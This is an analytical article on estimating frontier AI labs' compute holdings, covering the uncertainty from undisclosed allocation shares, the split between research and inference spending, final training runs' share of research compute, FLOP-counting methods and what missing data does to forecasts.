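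The central estimate of 46% looks slightly low. It leaves about 970,000 H100-equivalents for DeepMind's research and consumer Gemini combined, while the comparison with OpenAI suggests that research alone may have used nearly that many. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, from May 2026, also put the share slightly below half. DeepMind would use more than half of Google's total only if its part of Cloud were larger than all of Google's internal AI work unrelated to DeepMind.

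### How much of the error comes from the missing share

Epoch AI publishes an interval for each of the three numbers but doesn't calculate how much each adds to the error in the result. The following calculation does so from those intervals, assuming that the errors are independent and lognormal. A lognormal error means that a number is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor.

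The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. When errors are independent, their variances add up, and for a lognormal quantity the variance of the logarithm is proportional to the squared logarithm of the interval ratio. So if R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the interval ratios of the three numbers, the ratio R for the result follows from:

(ln R)² = (ln R₁)² + (ln R₂)² + (ln R₃)²

| Number | 90% interval | Interval ratio | Squared logarithm | Part of the uncertainty |
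|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.38 | 0.10 | 12% |
| Fraction in operation | 0.55–0.88 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 25% |
| Allocation share | 32–67% | 2.09 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Result | | 2.54 | 0.87 | 100% |

The calculated ratio of 2.54 is almost the same as the 2.53 from the full model, so the simplification barely changes the result. The allocation share accounts for about 63% of the uncertainty. If Google disclosed that share, the interval ratio would fall from about 2.5 to about 1.8, close to OpenAI's 1.7. With a disclosed share of 46%, for example, the interval for DeepMind would run from about 1.2 million to 2.1 million H100-equivalents. If Google instead disclosed its exact number of working chips but not the share, the ratio would fall only to 2.1.

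A more precise figure for Cloud's half would hardly help. Raising it from 45% to 55% lowers DeepMind's total share only from about 47% to 45%. The guesses about DeepMind's part of each half add far more uncertainty, in roughly equal amounts. The model also assumes that if one of these guesses is too low, the other probably is too, which widens the interval for the total share from about 29 percentage points to 35.

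Google's statement about Cloud still made DeepMind's share easier to estimate. Google gave no such split for 2024, so Epoch AI used a range of about 25% to 75% for DeepMind's share at the end of that year and called it "a fairly unprincipled guess". The resulting estimate is 420,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 214,000 to 775,000. The upper end is 3.6 times the lower end, partly because Google's chip count for that year is also less certain.

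The 63% depends on judgements about the ranges. If 25% to 75% were the right range for 2025 too, the share would cause almost 80% of the uncertainty, and the interval ratio would be about 3.4. The errors in the share and in the number of working chips may also not be independent. Much of the evidence about DeepMind's share concerns a number of chips, which Epoch AI converts into a percentage. One million H100-equivalents for research would be 29% of a fleet of 3.42 million but 38% of a fleet of 2.62 million. If Google has fewer working chips than assumed, DeepMind's share is therefore probably higher, and the two errors partly cancel.

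A disclosed share could also change the central estimate substantially. When Amazon published the number of Trainium2 chips it had deployed, Epoch AI (2026) cut its own estimate by 44%. DeepMind's share of Google's spending wouldn't exactly match its share of Google's computing power. If DeepMind gets the newest chips first, it has more computing power per dollar than the rest of the company.

### The same calculation for Meta

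Meta owned chips equivalent to about 2.31 million H100s at the end of 2025, of which about 1.72 million were in operation. The model allocates 52% of the operating capacity (interval 33% to 81%), or 892,000 H100 equivalents, to Meta Superintelligence Labs, then adds a small amount of rented capacity.

One weakness is the chip count. About a fifth of Meta's computing power comes from chips designed by AMD, and Epoch AI (2026) estimates Meta's 2025 purchases of them by extrapolating from estimates for 2024.

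The share is far less certain. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 said in passing that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, which would leave 40–50% for the lab. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the computing power that Meta added during 2025 to the lab. That estimate covers only new chips, but it leads to a similar share. In the model, the lab had 248,000 of Meta's 562,000 working H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If it also received half of the 1.16 million added in 2025, it would have had about 830,000 a year later, or 48% of the total. Epoch AI describes its range for the share as "rough and 'vibe-sy'", because Meta's public statements show that both the lab and the recommendation systems are priorities but don't give numbers.

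Using the same method as for DeepMind, the allocation share accounts for about 71% of the uncertainty in the lab's part of Meta's own chips. If Meta disclosed the share, the interval ratio for that part would fall from about 2.9 to about 1.8.

Meta's rented capacity adds about 91,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from zero to 279,000. The upper end would be higher without the financial accounts of CoreWeave, one of Meta's suppliers. Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave runs to the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. But in the first quarter of 2026, two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, brought in 65% of CoreWeave's $2 billion of revenue, and no other customer reached 10%. Meta was therefore paying at most about $800 million a year at that point, roughly a third of the contract's full rate. The model assumes that the lab used all the rented capacity, which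 may overstate the lab's share if Meta also moved advertising work onto rented chips.

### Why SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval

SpaceXAI is also part of a larger company, but its interval ratio is only 1.3, mainly because the lab was the only known user of its data centres at the end of 2025. Epoch AI therefore sets the allocation share at 100%. The lab merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX's prospectus then made the estimate more reliable.

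Most of the chip counts come from company statements. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 276,000 H100s. The first part of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to about 278,000 H100s. Two smaller quantities remain uncertain. The chance that some of the next 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were already running on 31 December is one in three, and the lab probably had another 30,000 to 122,000 H100-equivalents in rented capacity and at smaller sites.

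The interval is narrow because the model treats the 100% share as certain. If the social network X had used even 10% of Colossus, the lab's total would have been about 580,000, just below the bottom of the interval.

Since May 2026 that assumption has clearly been wrong, because SpaceX rents out part of both sites. An estimate for the end of 2026 should therefore have a wider interval, even though SpaceX now publishes more about its total capacity. Google's contract is easy to subtract because it specifies the number of chips, which are probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Anthropic's is much harder to subtract because the passage of the prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes gives both sites and a price, but no number of chips.

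Dividing customers' rent by an hourly price gives a wide range of estimates for how many chips SpaceX rents out. Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would rent 380,000 H100-equivalents at $4.50 an hour each, which is about what Google pays, or 685,000 at $2.50. Reflection AI's $150 million a month would rent another 46,000 to 82,000. SpaceX has about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI would leave between 350,000 and 690,000 for its own lab, a twofold range even before allowing for error in the total.

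Epoch AI expects to count SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor together in future because the two teams develop models jointly. This will avoid the difficult task of estimating how they split computing power, but the combined figure won't be directly comparable with the one for 2025.

### A rival's memo about Anthropic

The estimate for Anthropic doesn't need an allocation share either, but it relies on a weak source. In a leaked memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of its own. Epoch AI uses that figure with a range of roughly 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small to investors and may not have known Anthropic's true capacity.

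The rest of the calculation converts electrical power into computing power. About half of Anthropic's capacity probably consisted of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 980 for its Nvidia chips and TPUs. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100-equivalents. The power figure accounts for about 80% of the uncertainty, calculated by the same method as for DeepMind.

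Satellite images and permits, which are independent of the memo, suggest that Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi gave Anthropic between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total of around 1 million is plausible. The memo mainly affects how far the estimate exceeds 1 million.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the memo. According to press reports, Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, well below the three quarters that the memo gives for power. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic did much of its spending late in the year. Its accounts imply that about 40% of its compute expense for 2025, or $2.95 billion, fell in the fourth quarter. Averaging that figure with the next quarter's $3.4 billion and multiplying by four gives an annual rate of about $12.7 billion at the end of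 December. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, its annual rate had reached about $24.5 billion by then, which puts the ratio at about 52%. Cheaper chips could account for much of the remaining difference, since Anthropic relied heavily on Trainium2 and TPUs.

The memo also indirectly affects DeepMind's estimate, because the limit on Gemini's business use comes partly from Anthropic's estimated inference. OpenAI is therefore a source for three of the five estimates: its own, Anthropic's through the memo, and DeepMind's through comparisons with OpenAI and Anthropic. SemiAnalysis influences the estimates for both DeepMind and Meta. An error by OpenAI or SemiAnalysis could affect several estimates at once, so the five estimates support each other less than they seem to.

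### Checking the memo against Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts after Epoch AI had built the model, so they provide a separate check on it. An expense of $12.7 billion a year is about $1.45 million an hour. Dividing that by the hourly price of one H100-equivalent gives the number of H100-equivalents Anthropic could have rented at the end of 2025.

| Price per hour | Source of the price | Anthropic's compute (H100-equivalents) |
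|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | Bottom of the range that the model uses for Meta's rented chips in 2025 | 1.21 million |
| $1.60 | Top of the range in SemiAnalysis's survey of August 2025 | 0.91 million |
| $1.95 | The model's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024 | 0.74 million |

At 2025 prices, the accounts therefore suggest between 0.9 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The memo-based estimate of 1.19 million is at the top of that range and implies a price of $1.22. The bottom of the estimate's interval, 842,000, implies $1.72, which is possible if Anthropic was still paying under older contracts. The top, 1.72 million, implies $0.84, which is about what TPUs may cost Google itself, so an outside customer is unlikely to have paid so little on average. The accounts fit the lower half of the memo-based interval better than the upper half.

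The check could be off in either direction. Its prices come from contracts for Nvidia chips, and Anthropic's non-Nvidia chips were probably cheaper, so Anthropic may have had more computing power than the table suggests. But Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" expense may include costs other than chip rental, which would mean it had less.

The leaked figures behind the model's estimate for 2024 also look sound. Reuters reported from the draft prospectus that Anthropic's compute expense tripled in 2025 to $7.33 billion, which implies about $2.4 billion in 2024. The model uses a leaked figure of $2.5 billion for that year and produces an estimate of 209,000 H100-equivalents.

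The same check is less precise for 2026, because Anthropic now pays very different prices for different capacity. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter compute expense at $9.9 billion, or about $4.5 million an hour. That would pay for 3.0 million H100-equivalents at an average of $1.50 per hour each, or 1.8 million at $2.50. Contracts from 2025 would bring the average closer to $1.50, while short-term capacity would bring it closer to $2.50, and Epoch AI found that rental prices had risen by about 30% by May. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by reporting how much capacity it rents on short-term and long-term contracts, and what it pays for each.

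## How much goes to training, and how much to serving users?

Epoch AI's capacity figures for the five labs combine research, training and inference. To estimate one model's computation from such a total, an outsider has to separate research from serving users, isolate the final training run from the rest of research, and convert that run into FLOP. The evidence gets weaker with each step. Leaks and filings show the split between research and serving users for several companies, but Epoch AI has estimated the final run's share of research for only three, and most FLOP totals for leading models are outsiders' estimates.

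### Research against serving users

The table includes two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because they published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI took their figures from the listing documents and Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | Inference as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
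| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | $8.8 billion | 49% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents it gave investors in September of that year, so they include a projection for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" (spread in the accounts) over several years. OpenAI therefore probably spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, which gives $2 billion for research and $5 billion for research and training together. If OpenAI spread it over four years, the combined figure would be $7 billion and inference would be 20% of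 the total compute spending. If OpenAI didn't spread it at all, the combined figure would be $4 billion and the inference share would be 31%.

The inference figure is also uncertain. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a report of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting in 2024. Neither figure is likely to include what Microsoft spent on computing to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

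Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, based on revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported margin of 33% after inference costs. The $9 billion for research is a projection from press reports, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) used several months before the year ended. Together they come to $17.8 billion, slightly more than the $16.3 billion that Epoch AI now estimates for OpenAI's cloud rent. If the rent and inference figures are both right, inference took 54% of the rent. But Sevilla and colleagues assume elsewhere in their calculation that inference takes 40% of compute, so the evidence supports nothing more precise than a roughly even split.

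According to Cape Fear Advisors, leaked audited accounts show that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in the same year went to Microsoft. Microsoft supplied computing for both research and customers, and it received part of OpenAI's revenue, so the payment doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on training and how much on serving users.

The leaked figures for Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 add up to $6.8 billion, while its prospectus gives $7.33 billion. Inference was 37% of the total in the prospectus if the whole difference went to research, and 44% if it all went to inference.

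Alphabet and Meta don't report how much of their labs' compute serves users. In Epoch AI's model, Google DeepMind uses about 600,000 H100-equivalents to run Gemini for businesses, or 38% of the lab's estimated total. Including consumer use of Gemini would raise the share that serves users, but the 38% is the product of two guesses.

### The split in Anthropic's prospectus

For the first half of 2026, Anthropic's prospectus gives the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure and its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware calculated the other amounts needed to compare spending on training and serving.

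| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of compute | Origin of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 100% | Prospectus |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | At most 27% | Prospectus |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | At most 7% | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% | Tom's Hardware |

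The 27% is a maximum for serving paying customers, because the cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. If the maximum for free access is added, serving users took up to 34%.

A year earlier, paying customers accounted for at most 44% of compute. Anthropic's spending on them then grew 2.3-fold, while its spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Customers' share fell even though Anthropic, by its own account to investors, had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". With more chips, it might have spent more on serving them.

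Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. The method doesn't affect the total bill, but it could considerably change the share assigned to customers. Suppose customers use 25% of a lab's chip hours, researchers use 55%, and the lab keeps the other 20% free for sudden increases in demand. The lab could defensibly attribute 45% of the cost to customers by assigning the idle time to them, 25% by assigning it to research, or 31% by dividing it in proportion to use.

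### Work that could count as either

The cost of serving free users is the largest item that companies can classify in different ways. OpenAI reportedly spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, so most of the other $4.3 billion of its inference spending went to free users. If OpenAI treated free use as advertising, its margin after inference costs would rise from 33% to about 66%. It may already have done so in some reports to investors. Its sales and marketing costs rose from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues suspect that the 2025 figure includes inference for free users.

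Free use matters much less for Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* gives a projected 2025 margin of 50% for paying users alone and 47% with free users included. On projected revenue of $4.7 billion, the difference is about $140 million, or 6% of the cost of serving everyone. The ceiling that Tom's Hardware calculated for the first half of 2025 alone was $119 million, close to what the projection implies for the whole year, so it may be well above the true cost of free use.

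Comparisons between the two labs should therefore use the same definition. OpenAI spent about 25% of its compute bill on paying users in 2025, while Anthropic spent about 40% that year and at most 27% in early 2026. Counting all users, OpenAI's share was about half.

A lab's own staff also use its models, for example to write code or analyse experiments. The chips do the same work as they would for a customer, but Tom's Hardware groups this use with research because no customer pays for it. If staff use the models more, "research" spending can rise without more training.

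Labs also run finished models to produce synthetic data for training new ones, which is inference done for research. Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training even more closely. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the lab adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it may take most of the running time.

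Both count as research when computing is classified by its purpose, even though much of what the chips do is inference. Financial accounts generally classify computing by purpose, so someone who observed only the type of computation would find more inference than the accounts suggest.

### The final run and the rest of research

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research compute went to the final runs of released models.

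| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The totals come from OpenAI's leaked investor papers and the two Hong Kong listing documents. None of them gives the cost of final training runs, so Epoch AI estimated it from the models each company released. It shifted the release dates by about a quarter because companies pay for a model's training some months before releasing it.

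For most of the models, the calculation starts from an estimate of training FLOP:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assume a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second, which is the 16-bit speed of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. They put utilisation at 15–35% for most training and the price at $1.50 to $3 an hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. It would cost $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $5.6 million at 15% utilisation and $3 an hour.

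The estimate of OpenAI's final-run share depends mainly on GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about the machines that trained GPT-4.5 than about its FLOP total, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of roughly $390 million, about 80% of the estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs. The low ends give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion, which would raise the final-run share to at least 24%.

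The estimated share spent on final training runs also depends on the assumption about amortised research costs. These runs took 12% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 if that spending was $4 billion, and 7% if it was $7 billion.

MiniMax's higher share comes largely from its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu had to estimate the training cost of one of them, Hailuo 02, and their range runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs account for 12.2% of MiniMax's research compute, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure understates the share for the company's other models, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

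The totals from the listing documents are also uncertain. Denain and Wu use $141 million for MiniMax over twelve months, but Epoch AI elsewhere gives $142 million for only the last nine of those months. Both figures can be right only if they rest on different definitions of research compute. Z.ai's total includes computing services bought from other companies but not the cost of its own hardware. A higher total for either company would make the share for final runs smaller.

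The shares measure money, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between tests. If a final run gets twice as many FLOP per dollar as the rest of the spending, a run that takes 10% of the money performs about 18% of the computation.

Despite these errors, all three estimates are far below half, even though the companies differ greatly in size and business model. The estimates support the claim that final runs took a minority of research compute at these companies in 2024 and 2025, but they don't provide a reliable multiplier for other labs. Dividing the cost of a final run by these shares gives total research compute of 4.4 to 10.4 times that cost. Applied to the $5.93 billion or more that Anthropic spent on compute for research and internal use in early 2026, the same shares would put its final runs at about $0.6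 billion to $1.3 billion. Anthropic's filing hardly narrows this range. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, it contains only a warning that a training run may fail after weeks or months and cost "many millions of dollars".

Three cases are also too few to explain why the shares differ. A company behind the leaders could in theory skip many experiments by learning from published papers or by distillation (training a model on another model's answers). It could then spend a larger part of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai was also behind the leaders, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

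Assigning research costs to a single model is even harder. GPT-5 built on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, and probably on lessons from failed experiments. Sevilla and colleagues found no clear way to decide how much of that work to count toward GPT-5. As an illustration, they counted all research and development spending between the release of o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, about $5 billion. Some of that money must have gone to other projects, and some work on GPT-5 may have begun before April.

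### Two ways to count a model's FLOP

The first method uses the size of the model and the amount of text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple rule:

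training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's published figure.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by time, speed and utilisation. Meta reported that training the same model took 30.84 million H100-hours, with utilisation of 38–43% at 16-bit speed. Multiplying the hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, 989 teraFLOP per second and the utilisation gives 4.2 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The result is 10–25% above the published total, perhaps because the reported hours include interruptions or work outside the main run. Outsiders rarely have such detailed figures, so their errors are usually much larger.

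GPT-4.5 is a more typical case, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many parameters it has or how many tokens it was trained on. Epoch AI estimates ranges for the number of chips and the length of training, with middle values of about 63,000 H100s and 122 days, or 185 million chip-hours. At 35% of their maximum 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if 35% is exactly right, the low and high values for chips and days give a range of 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

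### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, the formula should use the number of active parameters, not the total. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters and 6.0 × 10²⁵ with all of them, which is 18 times too high. Outsiders may not know either parameter count for a closed model.

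Counting chips avoids that problem but needs a good estimate of utilisation, which is often lower for these models because the chips must exchange more data. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million H800-hours for the main part of training. Given the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the chips averaged about 35% of their maximum 16-bit speed, or 17% of their maximum 8-bit speed. An outsider who knew that DeepSeek did much of the computation with 8-bit numbers, and assumed 35% utilisation at that speed, would have estimated twice the true total.

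Reinforcement learning causes a different error, because the model generates many tokens that the lab doesn't use for training. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the lab trains it on a quarter of them. Generation takes two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on 2.5 trillion tokens takes another 1.5 × 10²⁴. Someone who applies the usual formula only to the training tokens misses 57% of the computation.

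Utilisation is also low during this stage, and there is little public data on it. Denain and Wu give a range of 5–20% in the main text of their analysis but 1–10% in the appendix. The middle values of the two ranges differ about threefold, so the cost of the same number of FLOP would too.

Synthetic data makes it unclear what to count as a model's training compute. Suppose a lab spends 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, 2 × 10²⁴ to generate text with it, and 10²⁵ to train a small model on that text. The small model's training compute is 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP if only its own training counts, 1.2 × 10²⁵ if generating the text also counts, and 1.1 × 10²⁶ if training the large model counts too. Epoch AI raises this question but doesn't answer it.

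### Estimates for Grok 4 and Grok 5

Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest published estimate for any model in 2025. That is 13 times the total for Llama 3.1.

Epoch AI also puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour, this would pay for 250 million H100-hours. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, each chip would have to run at 28% of its 8-bit speed or 56% of its 16-bit speed. The 28% figure is plausible, but 56% would be unusually high. The estimates of cost and computation are therefore most consistent if xAI used 8-bit numbers for much of the training, or if its own chips cost less than $2 an hour.

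SpaceX disclosed in its filing where it was training Grok 5, but not how much computing the training took. According to the passage Willison quotes, the model was "currently being trained" at Colossus 2 in May 2026. The site then had about 220,000 GB200 chips, equivalent to roughly 556,000 H100s. If half of them worked on Grok 5 for one month at 30% of their 8-bit speed, they performed 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of them worked on it for four months at the same rate, they performed 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much. Both scenarios are consistent with the passage. SpaceX could remove most of that uncertainty by publishing the number of chips used and the length of the run.

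### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the previous one. GPT-5 probably broke this pattern. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI has published neither figure.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In post-training, the lab makes it better at following instructions and solving problems. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Labs then found that much more reinforcement learning could produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a lab use about a tenth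 as much compute for pre-training without losing performance.

In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is rough and depends on the tasks used to measure performance. The $200 million for GPT-4.5 is also only illustrative, since Epoch AI's evidence about the chips and the length of the training run suggests about twice as much.

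The saving explains how OpenAI could make a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to a shortage of time and experimental compute. Post-training a larger model takes longer, needs more tests, and requires someone to design suitable problems. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a new model because Anthropic's were better at programming. It therefore seems to have pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that influenced the decision.

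This account is plausible, but it relies on general trends and on what OpenAI would have had reason to do. A very long reinforcement-learning stage could have made GPT-5's total training compute higher than Epoch AI expects. The account also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

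Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. It argued that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and that further increases would then require larger training runs. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but doesn't publish training compute for its flagship models, so its disclosures can't confirm the prediction.

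### Training compute in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their flagship models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and the use and effects of models after release. The researchers had also changed some of the criteria and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall in the average can't be attributed to growing secrecy alone.

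IBM, a large listed company, scored highest, at 95. xAI, which was still private, and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14. So independent developers also withhold technical details about their models.

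## What does missing data do to forecasts?

Forecasters use compute as an input that makes models more capable, as a limit on how many AI systems can run at once, and as a sign of how much money investors will put into AI. The missing figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs weaken forecasts about a particular lab much more than forecasts about the whole world.

### Three forecasts and the data they need

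Capability forecasts often extend the past trend in training FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and projects that this growth will continue through 2030. This forecast relies on training FLOP figures for the largest models, which most leading labs no longer publish.

Forecasters also need past compute figures to work out how much progress came from better methods. Suppose a lab's models improved in one year as much as they would have from a 12-fold increase in compute with the old methods. Better methods contributed a factor of three if the lab used four times as much compute as before, but a factor of four if it used only three times as much. The two assumptions give different forecasts of how fast models would improve if compute stopped growing.

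Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate of how many agents, meaning copies of a model that each work on a task by themselves, could run at once. The memory that suppliers ship with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents that use frontier models. The estimate needs data on memory supply, how fast chips run models, and the cost of an agent's working hour, but it doesn't need figures for any lab.

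Forecasts of investment use evidence about what lenders will fund. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's expansion, made up of $34.5 billion for TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term.

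That conclusion relies partly on the credit of Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt, up to a limit, and Google gave conditional support for the data centres. Investors lent only $4.5 billion of the TPU money without Broadcom's support, and charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported part. Even so, the loans give outsiders some idea of what lenders think of Anthropic. Google pays for DeepMind's chips out of company-wide funds, so DeepMind has no comparable loan.

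### How fast the labs' spending is growing

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. That is growth of about 4.2-fold a year from the middle of 2023 to the middle of that quarter. If the series stopped a quarter earlier, before the burst of short-term purchases, the rate would be 3.9-fold, so the result doesn't depend much on the last quarter.

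The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Its estimated cloud rent rose 2.4-fold in 2025, and Brockman's forecast for 2026 would be another threefold rise.

Computing power can grow faster than spending because chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. A lab that quadruples its spending in a year could therefore get about six times as much computing power. Anthropic probably got less than that for its money in 2026, since rental prices rose and it paid extra for short-term capacity.

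No comparable spending series exists for Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI takes its spending data mostly from reports of cloud bills, which a lab using its parent's chips doesn't receive. The series could "in principle" include depreciation and running costs for companies that own their data centres, but Alphabet and Meta don't publish those costs for their labs. In May 2026 Epoch AI said it didn't know enough about either lab's compute to measure its growth.

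Data are scarce for other labs too. In September 2025, You et al.'s database had only 11 records of compute spending, compared with 30 of revenue and 40 of staff numbers.

### Uncertainty measured in months

An interval ratio of 2.5 is easier to interpret as an amount of time. The conversion is a new calculation from Epoch AI's intervals, not one of its published results:

months = 12 × ln(interval ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

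If compute triples every year, a ratio of 2.5 equals 12 × ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3, or about ten months of growth.

| Lab | Interval ratio, end of 2025 | Equivalent growth if compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 1.3 | 3 months |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 8 months |
| Google DeepMind | 2.5 | 10 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.7 | 11 months |

The months measure the full width of the interval, so DeepMind could be about five months of growth ahead of the central estimate or five months behind it. If Google disclosed DeepMind's allocation share, the ratio would fall to about 1.8, or six months of growth, narrowing the interval by about four months.

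An error of ten months is small in a forecast about 2040 but large in a forecast of which lab will have the most compute next year.

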